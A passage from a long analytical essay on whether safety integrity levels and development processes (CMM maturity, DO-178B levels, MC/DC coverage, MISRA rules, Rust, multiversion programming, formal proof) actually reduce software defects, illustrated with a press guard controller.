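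Ladkin and Littlewood require "identical" inputs, while Thomas requires only that the test environment be "sufficiently" like the future one. The maintenance mode shows why the stricter requirement is reasonable at high levels. In the worst case, the controller fails on every input missing from its record. Without other evidence about those inputs, a SIL 3 claim is still justified after the move only if they occur less than once in ten million hours.

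Missed failures weaken the result. If operators notice only one dangerous failure in ten, the bound rises from 3/T to 30/T, and 30 million hours support only the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶. A guard interlock could easily have this problem, because people may not notice that it failed to stop the press unless someone was reaching in at the time.

The condition on internal state still allows software to store a series of temperatures to work out how fast a reactor is heating up, provided that the software returns to a defined state before its next use. For an operating system, however, a run lasts from start-up to shut-down, and the exact sequence of inputs in that time will hardly ever recur. Ladkin and Littlewood don't see how the client could show that the future distribution of inputs will match the logs.

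Software can have dependencies that even its developers don't know about. Ladkin and Littlewood report a case in which the developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

### Whether software failure is random

Daniels and Tudor object to treating software reliability statistically at all. They would say that a program's reliability is either 1 or 0, because software does not wear out.

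Ladkin and Littlewood agree that if a program mishandles an input, it will do so every time. The randomness in their model comes from the inputs, because nobody knows which ones the plant will supply next. The pfd is the total probability of the inputs the program mishandles. If a controller mishandles only one sensor reading, and that reading occurs in one demand out of 5,000, its pfd is 2 × 10⁻⁴. Butler and Finelli, who are pessimistic about measuring low failure rates, describe software failure in the same way.

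This seems to me a sufficient answer to the claim that deterministic software can't have a failure rate.

It does not resolve Daniels and Tudor's objection to assuming the same probability of failure on every run. Salako and Zhao (2022) acknowledge that this assumption and the assumption that runs are independent are mathematically convenient.

Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that adds one to a counter on each run and produces a wrong output when the counter overflows. It works 65,535 times in a row and is then certain to fail. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these runs never met the conditions for the Bernoulli model, because each run depends on the ones before it. An engineer using the model has to define what counts as a trial and reset the software before each one.

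In another of their examples, a program can't handle 29 February. If it is started on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure, then fails on 29 February 2020. Ladkin answers that the date is an input, and that no record justifies confidence about an input it doesn't contain. In their 2022 reply, Littlewood and Strigini call it a textbook mistake to test such a program without a proper sample of the dates on which people will use it.

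For a single unit, the formula would not have been very misleading. A failure-free record of 35,040 hours supports a rate below 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is too high even for SIL 1, and a program that fails once every four years is within that bound. But a fleet of a thousand controllers with this fault could complete 30 million hours in 3.4 years without running on a 29 February, and an assessor would accept them for SIL 3. All thousand would then fail on the next 29 February. Their hours were not independent, because every unit had the same calendar. Daniels and Tudor are right that a million copies running for an hour are not equivalent to one copy running for a million hours.

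Littlewood and Strigini defend the model for reactor protection systems, where demands may be a year apart and one outcome is unlikely to affect the next, and they point to more general models for other cases. They also note that Daniels and Tudor's own appeal to nearly 30 years of safe flying is a statistical argument. Both sides agree that nobody can confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour before a system enters service.

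Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption might hold for a software interlock that keeps no internal state, and the manufacturer's guard interlock could be written that way. At 360 press cycles an hour, 30 million hours is about 11 billion cycles, which an emulator running 1,000 cycles a second would complete in about four months. The claim would then depend on whether the simulated cycles matched those of real presses, including rare events such as a sensor failing halfway through a cycle.

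## Whether mature development processes deliver fewer defects

Billions of simulated press cycles are a realistic test for a simple interlock, but not for most safety software. So the dossier still depends on the first link in the manufacturer's argument, that a more rigorous process leaves fewer faults. Some of the most direct data come from firms that used the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), which the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University created to rate how well organisations develop software. Like IEC 61508, the CMM has a scale of levels with more demanding practices at each step, but it attaches no failure rates to them.

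### How an organisation gets its level

The CMM has five levels, which Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2011), in *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, describe roughly as follows:

- **Level 1:** People work ad hoc. Procedures may exist, but teams don't use them uniformly.
- **Level 2:** Teams use the same processes consistently, with limited training and few written standards.
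- **Level 3:** The organisation has defined standards and makes training mandatory.
- **Level 4:** The organisation measures its processes. According to McConnell, in *From Anarchy to Optimizing*, it can then use hard data to judge competing methods.
- **Level 5:** The organisation uses the measurements to keep improving its processes.

Each level above the first has "key process areas", such as peer review at level 3 and defect prevention at level 5. An organisation moves up when it follows most of the practices for the next level. SEI replaced the CMM with CMMI in 2002 but kept the idea of maturity levels.

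Maturity ratings differ in how independent they are. At the firm that Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter studied, outside teams carried out every appraisal. At Motorola, each project rated itself every quarter by scoring its activities from 1 to 10, and it reached a level when it averaged at least 7 in every process area associated with that level.

### Defect counts at Motorola

Diaz and Sligo (1997), in *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola*, compared about 34 projects in Motorola's Government Electronics Division. They measured defects per million "assembly-equivalent" lines, a unit that adjusts for the programming language. The average was 890 for the nine projects at level 2, 411 for five at level 3, 205 for eight at level 4, and 126 for nine at level 5. In an example in the paper, 500,000 of these lines correspond to about 100,000 lines of source code. At that ratio, the density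 falls from about 4.5 defects per KLOC at level 2 to 0.6 at level 5, a factor of seven.

But the teams found these defects during development. Diaz and Sligo also count a problem as a defect only if it escapes the phase of work in which it arose. If a reviewer catches a design mistake during design, it is an "error" and isn't included in the total. Suppose a team makes 100 mistakes and its reviewers catch 75 of them in the same phase, leaving 25 defects. If better reviews catch 85, 15 defects are left, and the defect density is 40% lower. If later testing catches all but two of the remaining defects in either case, customers receive software with the same number of defects.

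Most of the projects were also unfinished. Diaz and Sligo adjusted for this by counting only the completed percentage of each project's code, which is fair if defects are found at an even rate throughout a project. If many are found only in the final tests, newer projects look better than they are. The division had been trying since 1994 to start all new projects at level 5, so its level 5 projects may well have been its newest.

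Diaz and Sligo acknowledge that the CMM was not the only cause of the improvement, because the division was running other quality programmes at the same time. They did not adjust statistically for differences in project difficulty or staff, and they do not indicate how much projects at the same level varied.

### Following one organisation over time

In *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort*, Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000) studied 30 software products from one large firm to avoid differences between firms. They found that higher process maturity was associated with higher quality. Higher maturity itself required more effort, but the better quality saved more effort than the maturity added.

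Harter, Slaughter and Krishnan explain the method in an earlier conference paper, *The Life Cycle Effects of Software Process Improvement* (1998). They used data on 30 products with 3.5 million lines of code, written between 1984 and 1996 for a material resource planning system. They separately counted the defects that developers found before customer testing and those that the customer found before accepting the product. Their regressions controlled for size and for either complexity or the ambiguity of the requirements. Quality rose with each improvement in the process, but by less each time.

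Agrawal and Chari (2007), in *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time*, give the size of the effect in this line of work as a 1.589% increase in quality for every 1% increase in maturity. For a whole step, the relationship is

quality at new level / quality at old level = (new level / old level)^1.589

The formula gives a threefold improvement from level 1 to level 2 and a 1.9-fold improvement from level 2 to level 3, or 5.7-fold altogether. The improvement from level 1 to level 5 would be about 13-fold. But the formula treats the level numbers as quantities, as if level 4 were twice as mature as level 2. The data may also not extend above level 3, because the 2011 study covers what appears to be the same division, where the organisation had only reached level 3 after twelve years.

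The gain matters to the manufacturer's customers only if it lasts after delivery. In *Process Maturity and Software Quality*, Harter and Slaughter (2000) followed a similar set of 31 to 33 products into production. The direct effect of maturity on quality in production was of borderline statistical significance, with one-tailed p-values of 0.058 and 0.036 under two estimation methods. Products that were better at acceptance also stayed better in use. By the paper's coefficients, about half of the total gain in production came indirectly, through better quality at acceptance.

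### Whether serious defects fall as well

A process could remove hundreds of spelling mistakes from screens and leave the faults that crash the system. Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter tested for this using 7,545 defects from 7.7 million lines of inventory software. One organisation wrote the software over twenty years, while moving from level 1 to level 5. Developers and the customer both reviewed each defect's severity grade. The researchers counted a defect as severe if it stopped the program or made an important function fail.

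In their model, 80% of the defects that users find in an average product are severe if the organisation is at level 1, 68% at level 2 and 26% at level 5. For defects found before acceptance, the share falls only from 64% to 53%. In the raw data, the severity of those earlier defects has almost no correlation with level (−0.009), and the effect appears only once the model controls for other project characteristics.

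The benefit also depended on the project. Before acceptance, the severe share hardly changed with maturity for simple products and rose from 58% to 61% for small ones. It also fell less when the requirements were ambiguous, which is a concern for safety functions because a team with a mature process can correctly implement a wrong requirement. In production, however, maturity helped with small and simple products too.

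This study has the strongest design of the group. The programming language stayed the same throughout, the teams reused no code, and neither team experience nor staff turnover had a significant effect. But maturity mostly rose over time, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that improved over the twenty years, such as the developers' understanding of what this customer wanted.

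Hewlett-Packard's improvement programme had less encouraging results. Harter and colleagues report that after nine years the company had cut its defect density by a factor of six, but its critical and serious defects by a factor of only 2.5. Even a critical or serious defect is not necessarily dangerous, since a crash may leave a press safely stopped.

### The Team Software Process

SEI's most striking figures are for the Team Software Process (TSP), which it presented as a way for teams to put disciplined methods into practice (Software Engineering Institute, 2000). Engineers on these teams record their own time and defects. The slides *Basics of PSP and TSP for Systems Engineering* (Software Engineering Institute, 2006) repeat results from a 2003 SEI report by Davis and Mullaney. In 20 projects at 13 organisations, TSP teams averaged 0.06 defects per thousand lines of new or modified code.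 A chart compares this with 7.5 defects per thousand lines at CMM level 1, 6.24 at level 2, 4.73 at level 3, 2.28 at level 4 and 1.05 at level 5.

TSP therefore appears to be 17 times better than level 5. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, gives the same figure, 7.5, for typical delivered quality at level 1, so the chart seems to show defects that reach customers. But the slide does not give the counting period, and a product will have fewer known defects after customers have used it for a month than after five years.

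According to the slide, about a third of the TSP projects were "defect-free". At 0.06 defects per KLOC, a 20 KLOC project has 1.2 defects on average, and about 30% of such projects would have none by chance alone. A project can also count as defect-free because nobody has found its defects yet.

The results depend on how carefully the engineers kept their records. Software Engineering Institute (2010) later examined the quality of the data from a sample of TSP projects. SEI has a much larger set of records from training courses, covering more than 8,000 programs by 810 developers. In a mailing-list exchange with Thomas (2021), Roderick Chapman, who had taught the course, doubted that these records showed much, because individuals had written the programs as small exercises. Thomas still regretted that SEI had not published an analysis, because so little data on delivered fault density has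 been published.

### How size changes the density

Agrawal and Chari studied only projects at level 5. They collected data on 37 of them from four outsourcing firms, mostly business applications with an average size of about 360 KLOC. They counted the defects that customers found in the first three months of use, which is the clearest rule in any of these studies. Of all the factors they tested, including staff skill, schedule pressure and changes in requirements, only size had a significant effect on the number of defects:

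ln(defects) = 1.38 + 0.3 × ln(size in KLOC)

The equation predicts about 10 defects for a project of 20 KLOC and about 23 for one of 360 KLOC. The larger project has 18 times as much code but little more than twice as many predicted defects, so its density is 0.06 defects per KLOC, compared with 0.49 for the smaller one. This 7.6-fold difference comes from size alone and is slightly larger than the difference between levels 2 and 5 at Motorola.

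This also conflicts with Bishop's assumption that faults grow roughly in proportion to code. Three months may be too short for customers to use most of a large system. The equation is also imprecise, with an average error of about 49% when Agrawal and Chari used it to predict defects in other projects.

They conclude that high maturity reduces the influence of factors such as staff skill. Their data can't establish this, because the data include no projects at lower maturity levels and a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

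Comparisons of AI-written and human-written code must also account for code size. Suppose an AI assistant writes a controller in 40 KLOC that people would have written in 20, and customers find ten defects in either version. The AI-written version has half the defect density, but its customers are no better off. If defects are counted during development, an AI reviewer could distort the comparison in the other direction, because every extra fault it finds before release raises the count. A fair test would compare products with the same functions and count the defects that customers find over the same period.

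### What each study counted

The densities below are all per KLOC, but they do not measure the same thing. The Motorola figures use the conversion from the paper's example, and the 2011 study's figures are total defects divided by total code.

| Source | CMM level | Defects per KLOC | Which defects count | When |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diaz and Sligo | 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | 4.5 / 2.1 / 1.0 / 0.6 | Problems that escaped the phase in which they arose | During development, most projects unfinished |
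| Harter and colleagues (2011) | 1 to 5 together | 0.80 | All severities, found in testing | Before acceptance |
| Harter and colleagues (2011) | 1 to 5 together | 0.18 | All severities, found by users | In production, over a twenty-year programme |
| Agrawal and Chari | 5 | 0.49 at 20 KLOC, 0.06 at 360 KLOC | Defects that reached the customer | First three months of use |
| Software Engineering Institute (2006) | 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | 7.5 / 6.24 / 4.73 / 2.28 / 1.05 | Apparently delivered defects | Period not stated |
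| Software Engineering Institute (2006) | TSP teams | 0.06 | Defects in new or modified code | Period not stated |

The organisation in the 2011 study averaged 0.18 defects per KLOC in production across all five levels, about a sixth of SEI's figure for level 5 alone. The TSP teams' 0.06 matches what Agrawal and Chari's equation predicts for a large project at an ordinary level 5 firm. A buyer who took the lowest number in the table as a sign of the best process could be misled by differences in how defects were counted.

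A comparison can even reverse when the rule for counting defects changes. Suppose that two teams each write a controller of 20,000 lines of code. Team A makes 100 mistakes and finds 95 before release. Team B makes 50 but tests less thoroughly and finds only 30. Team A's controller goes to a thousand factories, which soon run into four of the five remaining defects. Team B's goes to ten factories, which find two of its 20 defects in the first three months. Team B delivered four times as many defects as Team A, but its customers found half as many.

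| Counting rule | Team A, per KLOC | Team B, per KLOC | Which looks better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found before release | 4.75 | 1.5 | B |
| Found by customers in three months | 0.2 | 0.1 | B |
| All defects in the delivered product | 0.25 | 1.0 | A |

Team A's product has a quarter as many defects as Team B's, but it ranks worse under both rules that someone could apply in practice. Nobody can count the defects in the last row directly, because most of Team B's are still undiscovered.

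### Who takes part and who reports

Firms choose whether to pursue a high maturity level, and those that can afford to may also hire better engineers, buy better tools or turn down badly defined projects. Any of these could reduce defects without the CMM. The studies of a single organisation largely avoid this problem, but Agrawal and Chari's four firms were a convenience sample from 141 level 5 organisations worldwide.

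McConnell notes that government and private buyers were starting to ask for a supplier's maturity rating. This gives firms a commercial reason to rate themselves generously and to classify doubtful defect reports as requests for new features. In the 2011 study, the developer and the customer checked each classification together, which makes such misclassification less likely. Agrawal and Chari warn that their self-reported data may give too positive a picture.

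Few firms publish such data. CrossTalk (2002), a software journal for the US defence sector, reported that it seldom received articles that openly shared it. Agrawal and Chari could obtain their data only under non-disclosure agreements. A company that spent heavily to reach level 5 and saw no change in its defect density would have little reason to publish the result, so the published cases probably exaggerate the average benefit.

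Some published numbers are projections rather than measurements. McConnell cites Lockheed figures in which the defect rate falls almost 100-fold by level 5, but the figures for levels 4 and 5 were projections. He adds that these projections resemble actual results from an IBM group that wrote software for the space shuttle.

### How the effect compares with a step between SILs

More mature organisations seem to produce software with fewer defects. Defects fall with maturity at Motorola, in the single-firm studies and in SEI's chart, and the controls in the single-firm studies make it unlikely that differences between firms explain the whole effect. The size of the effect is much less certain. With each step up the CMM, defects fall by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 at Motorola, 1.2 to 2.2 in SEI's chart, and two or three for the lower steps in the single-firm studies. Self-selection and selective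 publication probably inflate these figures, so halving the defects at each level is a fairly generous estimate.

Moving up a CMM level has a far smaller effect than the tenfold step between SILs, although the two scales do not correspond. The three steps from SIL 1 to SIL 4 reduce the permitted failure rate by a factor of 1,000, while three CMM steps at Motorola reduced defect density by a factor of seven. Even if Motorola's defects had also become less severe at the rate in the 2011 study's model, its severe defects would have fallen by a factor of about 18, or 2.6 per step. Lockheed's projected factor of 100 over four steps is only 3.2 per step. TSP's factor of 17 over level 5 is the only result larger than the tenfold SIL step, and it depends on an unstated counting period.

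For the manufacturer's 20 KLOC controller, SEI's level 5 density would mean about 21 delivered defects, Agrawal and Chari's equation about 10 in the first three months, and the TSP average about one. These defect counts don't give the controller's dangerous failure rate.

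## Whether higher levels and their recommended techniques reduce faults

The maturity studies compare organisations, whereas a SIL applies to one safety function. A more direct test of the manufacturer's first link would compare software written to different levels of the same safety standard. The closest published comparison involves the Lockheed C-130J Hercules, a military transport aircraft.

### Level A and level B on the C-130J

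Before Britain's Ministry of Defence took delivery of the C-130J, it decided to have a third party assess the software in detail, because the aircraft had so many safety-critical systems (Granville and Harrison, 1998). The analysts used static analysis, which examines code without running it. For example, they could check whether the program reads a variable before giving it a value, or work out what each path through the code computes and compare that with the specification.

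*Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (CrossTalk, 2003), by Andy German of the British defence technology company QinetiQ, compares code at levels A and B of the aviation standard DO-178B. The programs had between 3,000 and 300,000 lines and did jobs such as controlling engines, managing fuel and operating anti-skid brakes.

Levels A and B require almost the same work. In the same issue, Timothy Budden lists the same certification documents for both levels, and only the test cases and test results need more rigour at level A. Level A mainly adds a stricter measure of how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. According to *Detecting Bugs in Safety-Critical Code* in Dr. Dobb's, the riskiest code needs 100% modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), while the next class needs only decision coverage.

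*Efficient Test Data Generation for MC/DC with OCL and Search* (2024) quotes the usual definition of MC/DC, which is that tests must show that each condition in a decision independently affects the outcome. Suppose the controller should start the press only if the guard is closed and the operator presses the button, but the programmer has typed "or" instead of "and". Decision coverage needs one test in which the press starts and one in which it doesn't. A tester can achieve this with both conditions true and then both false, and the faulty program passes. MC/DC also needs the two cases in which only one condition is true. In one of those, the press starts with the guard open, which reveals the fault.

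German reports that static analysis found no significant difference in anomaly rates between level A and level B code. He concludes that even the most extensive testing doesn't remove the anomalies that static analysis finds.

Daniels, who led one of the analysis teams and whose paper with Tudor defends the aviation standards, rejects this conclusion. In a mailing-list thread, *Thorough Test Suite?*, Daniels (2019) says that most of the code had not yet been through DO-178B verification when the teams analysed it. If so, nobody had finished the extra tests for level A, and the comparison can't show whether those tests work.

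*SPARK*, a brochure from Praxis Critical Systems, the firm that sold the SPARK programming language, gives a different order of events. According to the brochure, a company called Aerosystems analysed the software after the aircraft was certified and found safety-critical errors in level A code. Daniels says that Aerosystems analysed about half of the software and his employer, Lloyd's Register, analysed the other half. He accepts that some of the code may have completed verification. His account of the timing seems more reliable, because he was there and Praxis was advertising a product.

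German also doesn't give the anomaly rates for the two levels or the number of programs at each. The rates he does publish, by language, vary so much that a twofold difference between levels could easily go unnoticed. The figures below are anomalies per KLOC. (PLM and Lucol are less common languages for control software.)

| Language | Worst program | Average | Best program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
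| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 (automatically generated code) |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| PLM | – | 20 | – |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 (automatically generated code) |
| Lucol | – | 12.5 | – |
| SPARK | – | 4 | – |

These rates are far higher than the defect densities in the maturity studies, partly because the analysts counted almost everything. Daniels remembers about seven categories of anomaly, from defects that could cause a catastrophe to spelling mistakes in documents. According to German, about 1% of the anomalies had safety implications. At the Ada average, the manufacturer's 20 KLOC controller would have 500 anomalies, about five of them with safety implications.

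German gives no rates by supplier, but suppliers seem to have mattered a great deal. Daniels (2014), in *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats*, another mailing-list thread, reports that the best C program had a lower rate than the average Ada program. He analysed the worst C program himself. A supplier with no experience of safety-critical software had hired a single contractor to write it. The code didn't match the design and the design didn't match the requirements, which a different language would not have fixed. Lockheed bought the part from another company instead.

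The figure for SPARK, a restricted form of Ada that tools can analyse more thoroughly, comes from a single program. That program's low error rate could be due to the language, the unusually precise specification, or the team. Praxis claims that SPARK code had a tenth of the error rate of Ada code, which had a tenth of the rate of C. In German's table, SPARK's rate is about a sixth of the Ada average, and the Ada average is between a seventh of the C average and almost all of it.

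Even if Daniels were wrong about the timing, the result would show only that MC/DC adds little to a process that already includes nearly everything else in DO-178B, not that level A software is no better than level D. Daniels writes in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014) that there is no public evidence of the defect rate achieved at level A, let alone of differences between the levels. He proposes that one team verify existing open-source software to level D, while another verifies it to level C and then does the extra work for B and A. Counting the defects found at each step would show what the extra verification finds, but not what a stricter process prevents while programmers write the code.

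The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) reports that evidence for certification schemes in general is "hard to come by". It describes how a higher grade can add documents without improving the product. Under the Common Criteria, a security standard with seven assurance levels, vendors of commercial products typically hire a contractor to write the required documents for a product that already exists.

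### What practitioners expect from good practice

Without measurements for each level, assessors often rely on experienced engineers' estimates of what good practice achieves. Ladkin reports that he, McDermid, Thomas and Peter Amey of Praxis agreed in early 2004 that good practice at the time delivered software with fewer than one defect per thousand lines of code. He adds that Les Hatton, who wrote C under his own strict rules, achieved about 0.24 defects per thousand executable lines, and that Praxis had achieved as few as 0.04 per thousand source lines with formal methods.

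The two units differ because source lines include comments. If half the lines in Hatton's files were comments, his density would be 0.12 per thousand source lines.

Some safety engineers regard the same figure, one fault per KLOC, as "world class" and anything below 0.1 as exceptional, according to a 2006 paper by McDermid and Kelly that Stroud (2026) quotes in *Experience with static analysis*. Bishop estimated three faults per KLOC for good commercial practice. These densities imply anywhere from 60 faults to fewer than two in the 20 KLOC controller. None of them applies to a particular SIL, and nobody in these discussions gave a lower density for SIL 3 than for SIL 2.

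Stroud's own case shows how much the count depends on who decides what is a defect. His firm, Adelard, analyses software in safety-critical systems already certified to a high integrity level. In the input and output modules of a mature, widely used process automation system, a static analysis tool produced 2,462 findings, or about 15 per KLOC. Analysts reviewed them by hand and reduced them to 95, merged related ones into 13 issues, and kept eight. That is 0.07 per KLOC, less than a two-hundredth of the first rate. The line count also fell, from about 166,000 to 120,000. A supplier could truthfully report whichever rate helped it sell its product.

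### Testing until the tests cover the code

Standards recommend individual techniques as well as levels, and researchers can test a technique under better conditions than an aircraft project allows. A lot of this research has examined structural coverage, the family of measures that includes MC/DC.

Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MC/DC Coverage Criterion on the HETE-2 Satellite Software*, studied the program that controlled a scientific satellite's orientation. They first tested it against its requirements and then added tests until they reached MC/DC. The added tests found important errors that the first tests had missed, including some that a weaker form of coverage would not have revealed. Reaching MC/DC took about 40% of the total testing time. Because the study covered only one program, it shows that MC/DC can find important errors but not how many it usually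 finds.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) looked for a general relationship between code coverage and fault detection in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*. They assembled 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs, made small artificial changes to the code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and counted how many changes each set detected. Larger sets covered more code and detected more changes. Among sets of the same size, however, the correlation between coverage and detection was only low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted detection no better than simple ones. The programs were not safety software, and artificial changes may be easier or harder to detect than real mistakes.

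A developer who must show 100% coverage can let a tool generate inputs until it reaches the target. In *The Risks of Coverage-Directed Test Case Generation*, Gay, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2015) compared this shortcut with random testing on seven example systems. Random tests often found as many faults as the same number of tests generated for coverage, and sometimes more. The researchers got better results by using coverage only to select among random tests. Those sets found up to 13.5% more faults than tests generated for coverage.

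These results are compatible. Dupuy and Leveson used coverage to find what their requirements-based tests had missed, and then had to think about each gap. A tool designed only to maximize coverage can execute a line without checking anything important about its result. The manufacturer could report "100% MC/DC" in its dossier in either case, so an assessor would have to look at how the team designed the tests and checked their outputs.

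### Coding rules and safer languages

C gives programmers many ways to make mistakes, so safety standards recommend restricting it. German puts the number of suggested rules at about 220 for C and about 80 for Ada 83. The best-known set of C rules is MISRA C, which came from the motor industry.

Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, tested the MISRA rules on an industrial project by comparing the lines that broke a rule with the lines developers later changed to fix a fault. Only a small minority of the rules identified faulty lines better than chance. The researchers warned that enforcing all the rules could make software less reliable, because each change to working code risks introducing a new fault.

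Their method can't measure the faults a rule prevented if the programmers already followed it everywhere, because there were no violations to compare. But the results are a good reason to choose rules by the faults they prevent instead of counting how many rules a project follows. They also suggest that cleaning up old code to satisfy a checker has less value than following the useful rules from the start.

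A safer programming language can rule out some mistakes. Google has been writing new parts of its Android operating system in Rust, whose compiler rejects most code that could read or write memory it shouldn't. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports one potential memory safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million, and he describes the difference as a more than 1,000-fold reduction.

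That estimate depends on a single event, a buffer overflow that Google fixed before release. If discoveries follow a Poisson process, one event is compatible with a true average of up to about 4.7 at 95% confidence. At that upper limit, the density would be about 0.95 per million lines, still roughly a thousandth of the density for C and C++. A greater uncertainty is that the Rust code is new, so attackers and researchers have had much less time to look for vulnerabilities in it than in the older code.

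The figure also covers only one class of fault. According to Google's chart, memory safety problems usually make up 70% of all vulnerabilities in the industry. If a language eliminated all of these and changed nothing else, 30% of the vulnerabilities would remain, a reduction by a factor of about 3.3. Rust does not prevent logic errors, so a controller written in it can still start the press with the guard open if its programmer typed "or" instead of "and".

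Android's memory safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), and in 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time.

Google's rollback rate, which measures how often developers undo changes that cause trouble, includes other kinds of mistake. For medium and large changes, it was about four times lower in Rust than in C++. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by Google's own Android developers, many of whom use both languages. This comparison is better controlled than the C-130J figures, although developers did not choose the language at random and Google is reporting on its own programme. A fourfold difference is impressive for one decision, but it is much smaller than a thousandfold difference.

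### Versions by separate teams

Another recommended technique is to have several teams write the same program and let the system compare their outputs. The standard test of this idea is still the experiment that Butler and Finelli cited, reported in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately, wrote programs to one specification. Their 27 versions failed together much more often than independent ones would have.

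Six of the versions handled every test input correctly, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. Different programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem, even when the mistakes were different.

The experiment used students rather than professional safety engineers. Extra versions can still help, because a vote among three corrects any failure that occurs in only one of them. But an engineer can't multiply the versions' failure probabilities to get the chance that they fail together.

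### Why the benefits of techniques do not multiply

The same problem arises when developers combine techniques for finding faults. German's experience was that reviewers walking through the code find about 60% of all anomalies. Suppose that the controller starts with 100 faults, that a walkthrough finds 60 of them, and that a set of tests would find 30 if the team used it alone. It is tempting to multiply the fractions that remain:

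100 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 28 faults left

This is correct only if the tests are as good at finding faults the reviewers missed as faults the reviewers caught. The real result could be better or worse.

| Overlap between walkthrough and tests | New faults found by the tests | Faults left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None: the tests find only faults that the reviewers missed | 30 | 10 |
| As much as chance would produce | 12 | 28 |
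| Complete: the reviewers had already found everything the tests find | 0 | 40 |

The two techniques have the same individual success rates in every row, but the second reduces the remaining faults by a factor of four in the first row and not at all in the last.

Reviewers and testers can find many of the same faults even if the testers don't know the reviewers' results. Suppose that half of 100 faults are easy to find and half are hard. The reviewers find 60 faults, 45 easy and 15 hard. Used alone, the tests would find 30 faults, which is 60% of the easy ones and none of the hard ones. After the walkthrough, five easy and 35 hard faults remain, and the tests find only three of the easy ones. That leaves 37 faults, compared with 28 if the tests had found 30% of the remaining 40. Knight and Leveson's programmers tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, and reviewers and testers can miss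 the same difficult faults for much the same reason.

Some combinations come close to the first row. One of the eight issues Stroud's firm found was in a timer. The processor copied a 32-bit clock value in two steps, so if the clock advanced between them, the program stored a wrong time. Stroud calculated that this would happen to one device about once in 21 years, so testers would be very unlikely to see it, but an analyst can find the fault by examining the code. Static analysis complements testing well for faults like this one, but only a record of which technique found which fault would show how often it finds faults that testing misses.

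The order of the techniques also affects how effective each one appears. In the second row of the table, the tests find 30 faults if the team runs them first but only 12 if it runs them after the walkthrough. If Daniels is right about the timing, later testing would have caught many of the anomalies that the C-130J analysts found, so their total overstates what static analysis adds to a complete DO-178B process.

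A technique's success rate also depends on how experienced its users are and how much time they take. Stroud's analysts had to judge 2,462 findings from static analysis tools, and a less experienced team could easily have dismissed the timer fault as a false alarm. If hurried reviewers find 30% of the controller's faults in a walkthrough instead of 60%, the same multiplication leaves 49 faults instead of 28, but the dossier would still record the walkthrough as completed.

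This makes it hard to justify claiming a tenfold improvement by listing additional techniques. If the controller's failure rate fell in proportion to its faults, one SIL step would mean going from 100 faults to 10. The walkthrough and the tests would be enough if there were no overlap in the faults they found. With the overlap that chance would produce, the team would need the walkthrough and four different techniques as good as the tests. With complete overlap, 40 faults would remain however many such techniques the team added.

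## Defect densities reached with formal methods

Reviews and tests can miss the same faults because each examines only part of what a program can do. A mathematical proof can cover every input, so it is an obvious candidate for the strictest safety functions. But engineers call software "formally verified" after proving quite different properties of it, and some of those proofs do not rule out a press starting with its guard open.

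### What a proof establishes

*Verification & Formal Methods*, a survey of 20 years of industrial projects, uses "verification" to mean confirming that something written in a formal notation has a specified property. An assessor therefore needs to know which property the team chose.

**A formal specification** describes what a system should do in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, such as Z, which uses set theory and logic. For the manufacturer's controller, it might state that the press starts only if the guard is closed and the operator presses the button. Writing the specification brings up awkward questions early, such as what should happen if the guard opens halfway through a stroke. Engineers can also prove things about it, such as that no two rules contradict each other, but neither the writing nor the proofs show that the code is correct.

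**Proof of freedom from run-time errors** shows that a program never attempts an operation the processor can't carry out properly, such as dividing by zero. Suppose the controller averages two sensor readings as (a + b)/2 in 16-bit arithmetic, where the largest number is 32,767. Two readings of 20,000 add up to 40,000, which overflows, although the average would fit. A tool can generate a condition for every operation that could fail, and engineers then prove that no input violates it, though the program may still do the wrong thing for other reasons.

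**Proof that the code meets its specification** goes further. Programmers state what must be true before a piece of code runs (the precondition) and after it has run (the postcondition). A tool then works backwards from the postcondition through the code. Take the programmer who typed "or" instead of "and":

code: start := guard_closed or button_pressed

postcondition: start = (guard_closed and button_pressed)

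Substituting the code into the postcondition gives the condition to prove:

(guard_closed or button_pressed) = (guard_closed and button_pressed)

This is false whenever exactly one of the two is true, so the proof fails and exposes the mistake. If the programmer corrects the "or", the two sides are identical and the condition holds for every input. Proving a loop correct also requires a statement that stays true on each pass and a separate argument that the loop ends.

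Even this proof depends on the postcondition. If the guard sensor sticks, guard_closed is true while the guard is open, and the verified program starts the press.

### What proof found on SHOLIS

The most detailed published figures come from SHOLIS, a system that warns a ship's crew when conditions are unsafe for helicopters to take off or land. *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?* (King, Hammond and colleagues, 2000) describes how Praxis developed it in SPARK, the company's restricted form of Ada. The program had 133,000 lines, of which 27,000 were Ada declarations and statements and the rest were annotations, comments and blank lines.

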